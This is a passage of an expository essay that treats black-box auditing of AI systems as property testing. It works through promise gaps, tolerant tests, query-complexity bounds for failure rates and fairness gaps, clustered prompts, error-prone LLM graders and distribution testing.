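# Property testing and promise gaps as a model for auditing AI systems

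## What property testing is and how an audit fits it

Property testing is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how to reach an approximate verdict on a very large object by examining a small part of it. The object might be a network with billions of links, or a function too big to write out as a table. A tester makes a few queries, such as whether two points are linked or what value the function takes at a given input. It must distinguish an object that has some property from one that differs substantially from every object with that property. Either answer is acceptable for an object that only just misses the property.

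An audit of an AI system has much the same structure. The auditor sends the model a limited number of inputs, examines the outputs, and must decide whether the model meets a standard of fairness, safety or capability. Usually the auditor has only black-box access, which means they can see the outputs but not the weights, code or training data. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) builds audit procedures directly on the definitions that follow.

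### Leaving out the middle

An algorithm for an ordinary decision problem must answer yes or no correctly on every input. *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography* (Even, Selman and Yacobi, 1984) defines a weaker requirement. A promise problem consists of a promise Q and a property R, and an algorithm solves it by correctly deciding whether R holds for every input that satisfies Q. On all other inputs, any output is acceptable. The paper applies this to code-breaking, where an attacker's method needs to work only on genuine keys and ciphertexts. A cipher that the method breaks is useless, whatever the method outputs on invalid inputs. Goldreich's *On Promise Problems (a survey in memory of Shimon Even)* includes "gap problems" among the later uses of the idea. These are approximation tasks in which the yes-cases lie on one side of a gap and the no-cases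 on the other, and the promise excludes everything in between.

Property testing is a gap problem in which the gap is defined by distance. A tester must distinguish inputs that have a property from inputs that are far from having it. *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing* (Goldreich, 2016) gives two small examples of how ignoring borderline cases makes a problem easier. One is deciding whether a string of n bits has an even number of ones. An exact answer requires reading every bit, because flipping any bit changes the answer. But every string is at most one flip away from having an even number of ones, so a tester that doesn't have to reject near misses can accept every string without reading any bits.

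Majority, the problem of deciding whether more than half the bits in a string are ones, is a less degenerate example. Deciding it exactly takes a number of queries proportional to the string's length, n. Goldreich proves this by comparing strings that have just over half ones with strings that have one fewer, and showing that q queries tell the two kinds apart with an advantage of at most q/n. In the relaxed version, the tester need only reject strings whose share of ones falls short of a half by more than ε. It can sample on the order of 1/ε² positions at random and accept if the average of those bits exceeds (1−ε)/2. The number of samples doesn't depend on n, so a string of a trillion bits takes no more queries than a string of a million.

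The parity example is worth remembering as a warning, too. A test can be cheap because the question, once relaxed, has become empty.

### The definitions

A property is the set of acceptable objects. The distance between two functions is the share of inputs on which they differ, and the distance from a function to a property is its distance to the nearest member of the set. A function is ε-far from the property if that distance exceeds ε (some definitions use "is at least ε"). A tester must accept with probability at least 2/3 if the object has the property, and reject with probability at least 2/3 if the object is ε-far from it. The tester's query complexity is the number of queries it makes.

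The 2/3 success probability is a convention. Ron (2025), in *Let's Try to Be More Tolerant*, recalls that the standard way to reduce the error probability to any chosen δ is to repeat the test, and that the number of runs grows only with log(1/δ). The majority verdict of k independent runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−k/18), by a routine bound on sums of independent trials, so 125 runs bring the error probability below one in a thousand.

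Some tests need fewer runs because they have one-sided error, meaning they never reject an object that has the property. A single rejection is then conclusive, so seven runs achieve what took the earlier test 125. A test with two-sided error can also reject an object that has the property. In an audit, the two possible mistakes are a false fail, which fails a system that should pass, and a false pass, which passes one that should fail. An audit can use a one-sided test when the standard is "no failures whatever", since one observed failure proves a violation. This doesn't work for a standard of "failures on at most 1% of inputs", because an unlucky sample can make a compliant model appear to exceed that limit.

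Property testing can be framed as a statistical hypothesis test. In *Property Testing*, Ron (2008) treats having the property as the null hypothesis and being ε-far from it as the alternative. Property testers normally hold both error probabilities to the same δ, but an auditor may care much more about one error than the other. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, therefore divide fairness audits into two tasks: certifying a violation, where false fails matter most, and screening for possible violations, where false passes matter most.

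### The linearity test

Property testing began with checking computer programs. In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld asked how to tell, from a few runs, whether a program computes the function it should. Fischer and Fortnow (2006) credit them with the first property-testing question, and Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan with the general definition. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron then extended the idea to graphs and connected it to machine learning in *Property Testing and its connection to Learning and Approximation*.

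The original property test, for linearity, is still the best one to learn from. Let f take a string of n bits and return a single bit. It is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x+y) for every pair of strings, where addition is bitwise and 1+1 = 0. The linear functions are the parities, each of which reports whether the number of ones in some fixed set of positions is odd. The problem is to decide whether f is linear or would need changes on at least ε·2ⁿ inputs to become linear (Raskhodnikova 2020, *Sublinear Algorithms*). The test picks x and y at random, queries f at x, y and x+y, and rejects if f(x) + f(y) ≠ f(x+y).

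A linear function passes every round, so the test's error is one-sided. A function that is ε-far from linear provably fails each round with probability at least ε, so a test with 2/ε rounds catches it more than 86% of the time. For ε = 1%, that is 200 rounds and 600 queries, whether n is 20 or 2,000.

The function that returns 1 only when the first two bits are both 1 disagrees with the nearest linear function on a quarter of all inputs, and a single round of the test rejects it with probability 3/8. A parity function with its value flipped at one of the 2ⁿ inputs is also not linear, but for large n the test will almost always accept it, because it can reject only if it queries that input. Under the definition this acceptance is not an error, since the function is neither linear nor far from linear and either answer is allowed.

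The definition also allows a test to reject the function with one flipped value. This is awkward for an audit, because real systems are hardly ever perfect, and a model owner (the party that controls the system and wants it to pass) would like some assurance that trivial flaws won't make it fail. Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld (2004) addressed this in *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation*. A tolerant test has an inner threshold ε₁ and an outer threshold ε₂. It must accept everything within ε₁ of the property and reject everything at distance ε₂ or more. The promise gap is the width of the band between these thresholds, g = ε₂ − ε₁.

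Tolerant testing is nearly the same task as estimating the distance, and Ron shows how to use a method for either one to do the other. Anyone who can estimate the distance to within g/2 can run a tolerant test by accepting when the estimate is at most ε₁ + g/2. Conversely, anyone who can run tolerant tests can estimate the distance by starting with thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3, using the verdict to rule out a third of the range, and repeating on what remains until the range is narrow enough. Tolerance requires only slightly more queries for some properties but prohibitively many for others. Iyer, Tal and Whitmeyer (2021) remark in *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* that going beyond weak tolerance usually takes entirely new algorithms.

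Yan and Zhang (2022) reached the same connection from auditing in *Active Fairness Auditing*. They observed that estimating a classifier's unfairness reduces to a series of property tests, one for each interval of width ε on the unfairness scale. They knew of no property testing result that provided those tests for the families of classifiers they studied, so audits can adopt the field's vocabulary more readily than its algorithms.

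### Who chooses the inputs

The linearity test requires the auditor to choose x and y and then ask for f(x+y). It doesn't work if the auditor sees f only on random inputs. Until the auditor has collected about n of these, the inputs will almost certainly have no additive relation to one another, so any answers would be consistent with some linear function.

*Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues, 2012) gives a single definition that covers several kinds of testing. The tester draws s inputs from a distribution D, without their answers, and then asks for the answers to q of them. Distance is also measured relative to D, so common inputs count for more than rare ones. If s is unlimited and D reaches every input, this is the classical model, in which the tester can ask about any input it chooses. If q equals s, the tester gets the answer to every input it draws, which is testing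 from random examples. Active testing lies between these two and suits cases where inputs are easy to obtain but answers are hard to obtain. The tester draws a moderate number of inputs and chooses which ones to ask about.

Balcan and colleagues restrict the tester to inputs from a pool because invented inputs can be meaningless. Doctors can run a diagnostic test on any patient in a database, but they cannot ask whether the same patient would still have the disease if she were ten years younger. Similarly, a made-up vector of word counts corresponds to no document that a person could classify. Choosing which inputs in the pool to label often recovers much of the efficiency lost to the restriction. For example, an active tester can check whether a function on the line equals 1 on at most d separate intervals with a number of answers that does not depend on d. Testing with random examples requires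 about √d answers, and learning the function requires about d. The pool helps less with linear classifiers in n dimensions when inputs come from a bell-curve distribution. There, Balcan and colleagues need about √n answers whether they choose inputs from the pool or use random examples.

Each arrangement has its counterpart among real audits:

- *Free choice.* A red team, a group that tries to provoke bad behaviour, may type any prompt it likes into a chatbot. So may a researcher who sends an employer's screening tool pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the name.
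- *Random examples.* An auditor reads a random sample of logged conversations, or goes through a court's or a lender's past decisions. The inputs are whatever people happened to submit.
- *Active testing.* An auditor holds a large file of genuine loan applications and pays to have a few of them scored. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) describes a near relative in which the model owner assembles the pool, partly to keep the queries from giving the model away, and the auditor selects the most informative items.

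The last design differs from active testing, where the pool is a random draw from D. If the owner builds the pool, a verdict about it applies to the population only to the extent that the owner chose fairly.

The medical objection applies to AI models in a modified form. Unlike with a patient, an auditor can test a model on any input, but scoring the output can be difficult. Nobody knows whether a fictitious borrower would have repaid, so an audit of accuracy needs real records with known outcomes. An audit of approval rates can use invented applicants, provided that they resemble the real ones.

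Auditors who must rely on random examples instead of choosing their own inputs lose little for most of what they measure, such as rates. *A Characterization of Constant-Sample Testable Properties* (Blais and Yoshida, 2018) proves that a fixed number of random examples, independent of the size of the domain, is enough to test a property essentially when one can split the inputs into a fixed number of parts and decide the property from the share of 1s in each. Linearity fails that condition, but "harmful on at most 1% of requests" meets it with one part, and "approves two groups at equal rates" meets it with two. The theorem covers uniformly random inputs, and Blais and Yoshida expect it to extend to other distributions.

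### The parts of an audit

Suppose a regulator says that a chatbot may give a harmful reply to at most 1% of user requests. The model is a function M from requests to replies. (Chatbots usually draw their replies at random, so strictly the input is the request together with the random numbers used.) A scoring rule φ, which may be a program or a human judge, takes the request and the reply and returns 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The auditor tests the combined function f(x) = φ(x, M(x)). The audit distribution D determines how much each request counts. The query complexity is the auditor's budget, measured in requests sent and replies judged. The regulator's limit defines the property, which is the set of all models whose rate of harmful replies under D is at most 1%.

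For a property of this sort, the distance to the nearest acceptable model can be calculated directly from the true failure rate p and the limit τ. If p is above τ, bringing the model into line means correcting failures with a total weight of at least p − τ. Correcting exactly that much is enough, though one may have to overshoot slightly when single inputs carry noticeable weight. So the distance is p − τ, or zero if the model complies. A chatbot with a harmful rate of 3% is at distance 0.02 from a 1% limit. With ε₁ = 0.002 and ε₂ = 0.01, the audit must pass every chatbot up to 1.2% and fail every chatbot from 2% upward. The test guarantees nothing about a near-boundary system, such as a chatbot at 1.5%.

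A system is within ε₁ of satisfying "at most τ" exactly when its rate is at most τ + ε₁. For a single rate, a tolerant test is therefore an ordinary test with a higher limit, and it avoids the difficulties that tolerance causes elsewhere in property testing.

Much of what auditors want to know does come down to rates. Couteau and colleagues work through a list:

- Accuracy is one rate, and so is the frequency of harmful or of useful replies.
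- The demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, takes four: the share of each group in the data, and the share of people who both belong to it and receive a favourable decision.
- Equalized odds, which compares the groups separately among people with good and with bad true outcomes, takes eight.
- An average rating becomes a rate if one also draws a random cut-off and records whether the rating reaches it.

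Dividing by the size of a rare group turns small errors in the underlying shares into large errors in the group's own rate, so the audit has to be more precise. The list includes robustness only in a weak form, as the average rate at which a random disturbance of the input changes the output. It excludes the stronger claim that no permitted disturbance changes the output, because that claim is not about a rate.

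The audit distribution determines a model's distance from the limit, and it probably affects the verdict more than any other part of the set-up. For example, a chatbot might be harmful on 0.5% of ordinary requests and on 20% of requests from people trying to misuse it. It passes a 1% limit comfortably if the audit samples only ordinary requests, and fails by a wide margin if the audit samples only hostile ones. If one request in twenty is hostile, its rate is just under 1.5%, which is in the promise gap.

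Auditors who cannot collect real requests may generate artificial ones, and Couteau and colleagues bound the error this can introduce. Their bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. If the generated data are within 0.01 of the real population by this measure, the overall failure rates of the two differ by at most one percentage point. For a group that makes up a tenth of the generated data, the bound on the difference in failure rates rises to about 22 points, which is almost no guarantee. Showing that the generated data are that close to the real population is a separate statistical problem, and solving it may take a lot of resources.

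The verdict also applies only to one fixed model, one scoring rule and one source of inputs. Updating any of them creates a new function, which needs a new audit.

Goldreich lists circumstances in which a test can reasonably ignore objects that neither have the property nor are far from it, and audits meet some of these better than others. Nobody can try every input to a chatbot, so some approximation is unavoidable. A quick test also makes sense as a screen before a longer investigation, provided that bad systems are not too rare. Another justification is that the objects met in practice either have the property or are far from it, which seems doubtful for AI systems. If an owner knows that the limit is 1%, and every further reduction makes the system less useful, the owner has a reason to stop at about 1%, where the test is weakest. The last justification is that an object close to the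 property is nearly as good as one that has it. This may well be true for a chatbot at 1.1%, but whether it is true at 1.9% depends on the harm, which a theorem cannot assess.

### Difference or ratio

When a standard compares groups, an auditor has to choose how to measure distance from it. Suppose the standard is parity, meaning equal approval rates, and a lender approves 6% of applicants from one group and 3% from another. The lender is 0.03 from parity if distance is the difference between the rates, but 0.5 from parity if distance is one minus the smaller rate over the larger. A second lender that approves 63% and 60% has the same difference of 0.03 but a ratio distance of only about 0.05. Both lenders pass a rule that allows a difference of 0.05. Only the second passes a rule that allows a ratio distance of 0.2, which is the form of the four-fifths rule in American employment practice.

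Both measures are legitimate. The difference measures how many people in a hundred would have been treated differently, and the ratio measures how much worse one person's chances are than another's. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. If we count the first lender's refusals (94% against 97%) instead of its approvals, its ratio distance drops from 0.5 to about 0.03, though its decisions are the same.

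The standard distance in property testing, the share of behaviour that would have to change, gives another result. The smallest change is to alter decisions in the smaller group, so the distance is the difference in approval rates multiplied by that group's share of applicants. With groups of equal size, the first lender's distance is 0.015. If the group with the 3% approval rate makes up a tenth of applicants, the distance is 0.003, and a tolerant test with ε₁ = 0.005 would have to pass the lender even though it approves that group half as often as everyone else. Couteau and colleagues call the choice of distance a normative question and leave it open in their framework. Tang and colleagues likewise hold that the legal, ethical or practical context has to determine the tolerable disparity before the statistical analysis begins.

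## How many queries it takes to audit a rate

When a standard is written as a rate, probability theory determines how many queries an audit needs. The auditor draws n requests independently from the audit distribution, scores the replies and counts the failures. The count behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin that lands heads with probability p, the system's true failure rate. The auditor has to distinguish an acceptable p from an unacceptable one.

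### When no failure is allowed

The simplest audit passes a system only if every reply is clean. A system with failure rate ε gives n clean replies in a row with probability (1−ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). This bound falls to δ when n reaches ln(1/δ)/ε. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 300 queries, and solving (1−ε)ⁿ = δ exactly gives 299. Systems with higher failure rates are even less likely to pass, so about 300 clean replies exclude every failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives 2,996 queries at 95% confidence and 4,606 at 99% for a failure rate of 0.1%. Testing for a rate one-tenth as high therefore takes about ten times as many queries, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 54% more.

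The 95% means that the procedure passes a system with a 1% failure rate at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a system that passed is good, which also depends on how common bad systems are.

The rule often rejects good systems. A chatbot that fails on 0.1% of requests, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 queries. To pass 95% of the time, its failure rate must be below about 0.017%, or one in 5,800. The rule is in effect a test with two thresholds, at 0.017% and 1%. Allowing a few failures narrows the gap between them. An auditor who allows one failure needs 473 queries to keep the same protection against a 1% rate, and the lower threshold rises to 0.075%. With two failures allowed in 628 queries, it rises to 0.13%.

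Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) show in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that the number of queries needed can depend on which error the tester most needs to avoid. Their example is distinguishing a rate of zero from a rate of ε. This test has one-sided error, so the auditor needs queries only to guard against false passes. When both thresholds are above zero, the auditor also needs queries to guard against false fails.

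### The cost of a gap between two thresholds

A tolerant test must pass any system with a failure rate of at most p₁ and fail any system with a rate of at least p₂ = p₁ + g. After n queries, the expected numbers of failures at these two rates differ by ng, while the chance variation in each count grows only with the square root of n. With enough queries, the difference therefore exceeds the chance variation, but halving g quadruples the number of queries needed.

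Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise. If n independent results each lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their average exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²), and the same holds for falling short. The proof in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, has four steps:

1. Replace the sum of the deviations, S, by e^(λS) for some positive λ, which turns a large deviation into a very large number.
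2. Apply Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity exceeds a level with probability at most its average divided by that level.
3. Use independence to split the average of e^(λS) into n separate factors, each of which is at most e^(λ²/8).
4. Choose the λ that makes the resulting bound smallest.

The auditor now puts the cut-off halfway between p₁ and p₂. A wrong verdict on a system outside the gap requires the observed rate to be off by at least g/2, which has probability at most e^(−ng²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives

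n = 2 ln(1/δ) / g².

With 5% error each way, this is about 6/g². A gap of one percentage point takes about 59,900 queries.

The third step relies on the results being independent, and the textbook warns that the average of dependent results may never settle on the true rate. The inequality still holds, however, when prompts are drawn from a fixed file without repeats. The auditor must also fix n in advance, because stopping when the results look favourable invalidates the argument.

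### Why every test must pay this price

Any way of analyzing the replies needs at least on the order of 1/g² queries. The proof uses the two-point method, which *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) describes as a recurring device for lower bounds. One picks two cases that require different answers and shows that they produce nearly the same data.

Let chatbot A have failure rate p₁ and chatbot B have failure rate p₂. Any test based on n random queries classifies each possible list of n results as a pass or a fail. If the test's error probability is δ, it fails B with probability at least 1−δ and fails A with probability at most δ. So the total probability of the lists that lead to a fail must be at least 1−2δ higher under B than under A. If n is too small, no set of lists has a gap that large.

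To show this, one measures how much a single query reveals by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable a result is under one chatbot than under the other:

kl = p₁ ln(p₁/p₂) + (1−p₁) ln((1−p₁)/(1−p₂)).

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) uses two facts about this quantity to prove such a bound for coins that are nearly fair. Divergences add over independent observations, so n queries have divergence n·kl. And by Pinsker's inequality, if any event differs in probability by d between two distributions, their divergence is at least 2d². Together these give 2(1−2δ)² ≤ n·kl. Since kl is at most g²/(p₂(1−p₂)), it follows that

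n ≥ 2(1−2δ)² p₂(1−p₂) / g².

For rates near one half and 5% error probabilities, this is about 0.4/g² queries. Hoeffding's inequality shows that 6/g² queries are enough. The two numbers differ by a factor of 15, but both scale as 1/g².

Pinsker's inequality gives a weak lower bound when δ is very small, because (1−2δ)² never exceeds 1. A version of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality in *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) implies that n must be at least (ln(1/(2δ)) − 1/e)/kl, so the lower bound also grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. To distinguish rates of 1% and 2% with a 5% chance of error, every test based on random requests needs at least 621 queries.

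Choosing the inputs doesn't help in the worst case, since the failures may follow no pattern an auditor could exploit. Couteau and colleagues prove that even if the auditor picks the inputs, auditing an unweighted rate takes on the order of 1/g² evaluations, including any the model owner runs. The owner can run most of these, but if the input distribution is unknown and the rate is well away from 0 and 1, the auditor still needs on the order of 1/g² fresh samples. Active fairness audits can sometimes use fewer evaluations by drawing on knowledge of the kind of classifier under test.

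### What small rates save

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, that of a fair coin. A single result has variance p(1−p), where p is the failure rate. This is 0.25 for a fair coin but only about 0.015 for a failure rate of 1.5%, so the number of failures varies much less from sample to sample when failures are rare.

A normal approximation, which treats the count as following a bell curve, takes advantage of this. For 5% error each way, the cut-off should lie 1.645 standard deviations above the expected count at p₁ and 1.645 below the expected count at p₂. This gives

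n = 1.645² × (√(p₁(1−p₁)) + √(p₂(1−p₂)))² / g².

| Pass at or below | Fail at or above | Queries (normal approximation) | Queries (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1,550 | 59,900 |
| 1.2% | 2% | 2,620 | 93,600 |
| 1.4% | 1.6% | 39,900 | 1,500,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 15,700 | 5,990,000 |
| 10% | 11% | 10,200 | 59,900 |
| 49.5% | 50.5% | 27,100 | 59,900 |

At 1,550 queries, the expected numbers of failures for rates of 1% and 2% are 15.5 and 31, with standard deviations of about 4 and 5.5. The approximation is good here, since an exact binomial calculation gives about 1,570 queries, where the system passes if it has at most 22 failures. The exact calculation is safer when only one or two failures are expected at the lower threshold.

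The second row is the chatbot audit from the previous section. In the third row, the regulator wants to decide cases much closer to 1.5%, and a gap one-fifth as wide requires about 26 times as many queries. The fourth row shows that smaller rates don't always reduce the number of queries. If both thresholds shrink tenfold, the variance falls about tenfold but g² falls a hundredfold, so the audit requires ten times as many queries.

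If the true rate is p, the chance of observing a rate at least as extreme as x is at most e^(−n·kl), where kl is now the divergence between x and p. This bound does not rely on the normal approximation. With the best cut-off, about 1.44%, it guarantees that 3,430 queries are enough to separate 1% from 2%. The true requirement, about 1,570, lies between this figure and the lower bound of 621.

One formula gives both the 1/ε queries needed for the zero-failure rule and the 1/g² queries needed to detect a gap g. Pensia and colleagues recall that when both error probabilities equal δ, the number of queries needed is proportional to ln(1/δ) divided by the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions. For two small failure rates, p₁ and p₂, the squared distance is roughly (√p₂ − √p₁)²/2. If p₁ is zero, this equals p₂/2, so the number of queries is proportional to 1/p₂. If the gap is narrow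 compared with the rates themselves, it is about g²/(8p₁), so the number of queries is proportional to p₁/g².

An audit needs fewer queries if it allows a larger chance of one kind of error. Separating 1% from 2% takes about 790 queries with a 5% chance of a false fail and a 20% chance of a false pass. With a 20% chance of a false fail and a 5% chance of a false pass, it takes about 990. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, has a calculator for a related problem, the number of test items needed to detect a given difference between two models. Its documentation uses the common target of 80% power, which means a 20% chance of missing a real difference of that size. An auditor who copies that convention may be accepting a 20% chance of a false pass.

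### Comparing groups

To estimate a demographic parity gap, an auditor measures two rates and subtracts. The difference is within 0.05 of the truth if each rate is within 0.025. By the union bound, the chance that at least one estimate misses is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so the auditor can allow each group a 2.5% chance of error and keep the total to at most 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, applied in both directions, then gives ln(2/0.025)/(2 × 0.025²), or about 3,500 queries per group.

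This is the random-sampling baseline in *Active Fairness Auditing* with its constants filled in. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference, as its general form permits, gives the same guarantee with about 1,480 queries per group. The normal approximation gives about 770, even for approval rates near one half. However, an accuracy of 0.05 supports only a test with a promise gap of 0.1. To pass lenders with a parity gap of up to 0.05 and fail those at 0.10 or more, the auditor has to estimate the gap to within 0.025, which takes about 14,000 queries per group with the baseline method.

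If a group makes up 1% of the records, an auditor who draws records at random needs about 350,000 of them to find 3,500 members. *Active Fairness Auditing* avoids this problem by assuming that neither group is rare. When the records include group membership, rarity raises sample complexity more than query complexity, because the auditor can discard the other records without sending them to the model. If membership has to be established for each record, or the data are logged conversations with no information about the user, nearly all the effort goes to records from outside the group.

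Testing many groups also takes more queries. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false fail, has a 64% chance of wrongly finding at least one violation in a system that is fair to all 20 groups. Dividing the 5% equally among the 20 groups raises the requirement from about 3,500 to 5,350 queries per group, or 107,000 in total. With 1,000 groups, it is about 8,500 per group and 8.5 million in total. The number of queries per group grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so most of the increase in the total comes from having to sample every group. Overlapping groups can share queries, since one applicant may count as a woman, a pensioner and a resident of a particular region.

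*evalci* includes Holm's procedure, which is less conservative than dividing δ equally among the k tests. It compares the smallest p-value with δ/k, the next smallest with δ/(k−1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The library applies the correction to every comparison made, including those a user might prefer not to report.

### Repeated and related prompts

Prompt sets often contain groups of related prompts, such as paraphrases, translations, or questions about one passage. If a chatbot mishandles one prompt in a group, it will probably mishandle the others, so ten related prompts provide less information than ten unrelated ones. The standard correction in survey sampling is Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models. If prompts come in clusters of m whose results have correlation ρ, the auditor must multiply the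 number of queries by 1 + ρ(m−1). With ten paraphrases of each request and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7, and the audit that took 1,550 queries takes about 5,740.

The effect is large in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without allowing for clusters. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. Since precision improves with the square root of the sample size, those questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which puts 250 mathematics problems into ten languages each, the ratio was 1.88. Simulations in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), with 250 clusters of 8 to 24 questions, gave average ratios of 1.4 to 2.1, so an audit would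 need about two to four times as many queries to match the precision of independent ones.

Correlated replies also weaken the zero-failure rule. If 300 clean replies come from 30 topics, and the replies within each topic always agree, the auditor has only 30 independent observations. These are enough to exclude a failure rate of 10%, but not 1%.

Repeating a question reduces the randomness from the model's answers, but not the randomness from which questions the auditor drew. In Miller's example, question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Asking every question twice reduces the variance of the estimated score by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. If new prompts cost no more than repeats, they are the better choice. Miller also advises against making the model's answers less random just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test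 and can increase the variance between questions.

### Graders that make mistakes

The scoring rule φ is often another language model, and it makes errors of its own. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes such a grader by two numbers, which for an audit of harm are its sensitivity, the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless replies that it clears. The flagged rate is then

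p × sensitivity + (1−p) × (1 − specificity).

A grader that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones will flag 2.88% of replies from a chatbot whose true rate of harmful replies is 1%, and 3.76% from a chatbot whose true rate is 2%. An auditor who treated these flag rates as the true rates would fail both chatbots. The auditor would also fail a harmless chatbot, because the grader would flag 2% of its replies. The zero-failure rule becomes useless, since a harmless chatbot has only about a 0.2% chance of getting through 300 queries without a flag.

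An auditor who knows the two error rates exactly can easily remove the bias, but still needs about 4,460 queries to separate 1% from 2%, nearly three times as many as with a perfect grader. The number rises because the gap between the flagged rates is 0.88 percentage points instead of 1, and because the false flags add noise.

In practice, the auditor has to estimate the error rates by having people label a sample of replies. When harm is rare, this may take more work than the audit itself. If the specificity estimate is off by half a percentage point, the corrected harm rate shifts by more than half a point, which is most of the gap between 1% and 2%. Measuring a specificity of 98% to within half a point, at 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 human-labelled harmless replies.

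Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises a grader's quality by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The gap between two flagged rates is J times the true gap, so the variance of the standard corrected estimate grows in proportion to 1/J². Fiedler measured J for two AI judges marking two models' answers to mathematics and biology questions and found values from 0.09 to 0.67. The correction roughly doubles the variance when J is 0.67 and multiplies it by more than a hundred when J is 0.09. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, so an auditor can't safely measure a grader's errors on one system and reuse the figures for another.

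Human grading creates a similar difficulty because the auditor and the model owner may disagree about what counts as harmful. Couteau and colleagues analyse audits in which each side scores replies separately. If their scores differ by κ on average, the usable promise gap in these protocols shrinks from g to g − 2κ. With thresholds of 1% and 2%, an average disagreement of half a percentage point leaves no gap.

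## Testing whole distributions, and what tolerance costs

A failure rate describes a distribution with only two outcomes, but some audits have to compare distributions with thousands or millions. An auditor may need to check whether software that generates random six-digit codes issues all million equally often, whether artificial requests follow the same distribution as real ones, or whether a paid service runs the model it advertises. Distribution testing is the branch of property testing that studies such questions. The auditor draws m independent samples from an unknown distribution p over n possible outcomes and uses them to reach a verdict about p.

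Canonne (2020), in *A Survey on Distribution Testing*, covers three basic problems, each more general than the one before:

- *Uniformity testing.* Does p give every outcome probability 1/n, or is it far from doing so?
- *Identity testing.* The auditor has a full description of a reference distribution q. Is p equal to q or far from it?
- *Closeness testing.* The auditor knows neither p nor q but can sample from both. Are they equal or far apart?

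The six-digit codes call for a uniformity test, and the comparison of artificial with real requests calls for a closeness test.

Many results in this field use the ℓ1 distance, which adds up |pᵢ − qᵢ| over all outcomes. It is twice the total variation distance, so if two distributions are 0.1 apart in ℓ1, no event differs in probability by more than five percentage points. Here ε, ε₁ and ε₂ are ℓ1 distances, so an auditor who starts from a limit on total variation has to double it first.

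### Counting collisions

The obvious method is to estimate the probability of each of the n outcomes, which takes on the order of n/ε² samples, or 100 million for a million outcomes and ε = 0.1. A uniformity test needs far fewer because it counts collisions, which are pairs of samples that show the same outcome, instead of estimating individual probabilities.

Two independent draws from p match with probability Σpᵢ². This sum has a minimum of 1/n, reached when p is uniform. If p is at distance ε from uniform, the sum is at least (1+ε²)/n, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The auditor therefore has to distinguish a match probability of 1/n from one at least 1+ε² times as large.

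A sample of m draws contains about m²/2 pairs, so a uniform distribution over n outcomes produces about m²/(2n) collisions, or matching pairs. The same arithmetic explains why 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. The number of collisions varies randomly by about its square root, m/√(2n). A distribution at distance ε from uniform adds at least ε²m²/(2n) collisions, which clearly exceeds the random variation once m is a few times √n/ε².

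For a million outcomes and ε = 0.1, √n/ε² is 100,000, a thousandth of the figure for learning the distribution, with constant factors left out of both. By a normal approximation, a test with a 5% chance of error in each direction needs about 470,000 draws. A sample of that size contains about 110,000 collisions on average if p is uniform, and at least 1,100 more if p is at distance 0.1 from uniform. Even when p is uniform, more than 60% of the outcomes never appear in the sample.

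The first analysis of the collision test, by Goldreich and Ron, gave a sample size of √n/ε⁴. Canonne credits Paninski with reducing this to √n/ε², by counting the outcomes that appear exactly once, and with proving that no test can do better. An example shows why √n samples are needed. A distribution that divides all the probability equally among a randomly chosen half of the outcomes is very far from uniform. But a sample much smaller than √n, whether from this distribution or the uniform one, will almost certainly contain no repeats, and a list of distinct outcomes doesn't help the auditor tell which distribution it came from.

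Identity testing also takes about √n/ε² samples. One method groups outcomes that have similar probabilities under the reference distribution q, tests for uniformity inside each group, and then compares the groups' total probabilities with those under q. For many choices of q, fewer samples are enough. If q is the distribution of the number of heads in n coin tosses, about n^(1/4)/ε² samples are enough, because nearly all the probability falls on about √n outcomes.

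Closeness testing is harder because the auditor doesn't know how many collisions to expect. A few common outcomes may produce most of them and drown out differences among the rare ones. The number of samples needed is on the order of

max(n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √n/ε²).

For a million outcomes and ε = 0.1, the first term is larger, at about 215,000. The second term is larger when ε is below n^(−1/4), which is about 0.03 here.

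### Small differences that fail the test

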